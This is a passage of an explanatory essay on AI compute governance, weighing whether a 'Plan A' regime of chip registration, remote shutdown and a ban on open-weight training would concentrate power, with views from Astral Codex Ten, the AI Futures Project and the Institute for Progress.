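The main objection to strict control of compute is that it gives someone too much power. AI chips have many more uses and users than uranium, which people often compare them to. A government can monitor every nuclear power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but inspectors who had to know what each AI chip was doing could see a great deal of private business. Whoever decided which uses to allow would have power over much of the economy, and a government might use that power to stay in office permanently.

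Astral Codex Ten replies that this kind of regulation is ordinary. American factories that make addictive medicines already register, accept inspections and keep their products secure, and most people's freedom hasn't suffered. In January 2026, the US government also introduced several rules that require chipmakers to check on their customers, and hardly anyone objected. Ordinary laptops and phones would be exempt, at least at first.

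This answers the worry about surveillance well, but the worry about power less well. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would each eventually be able to shut down the chips in any registered data centre, whereas no medicines regulator can shut down another country's industry. From 2030, the plan would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Plan A is meant to make up for this by requiring companies to publish their research and giving other countries a share of the compute. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could adopt the restrictions and drop the parts that share power.

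In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that such laws should cover only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, shouldn't put careful developers at a disadvantage, and shouldn't create an agency that is easy to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, also warns that governments that wait too long may respond to public anger with badly thought-out laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

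Doing nothing could concentrate power too, if one company or government develops advanced AI first. An attack might concentrate it faster, because the emergency would give leaders a reason to take over the surviving chips without the debate, published rules or foreign inspectors that a treaty would involve.
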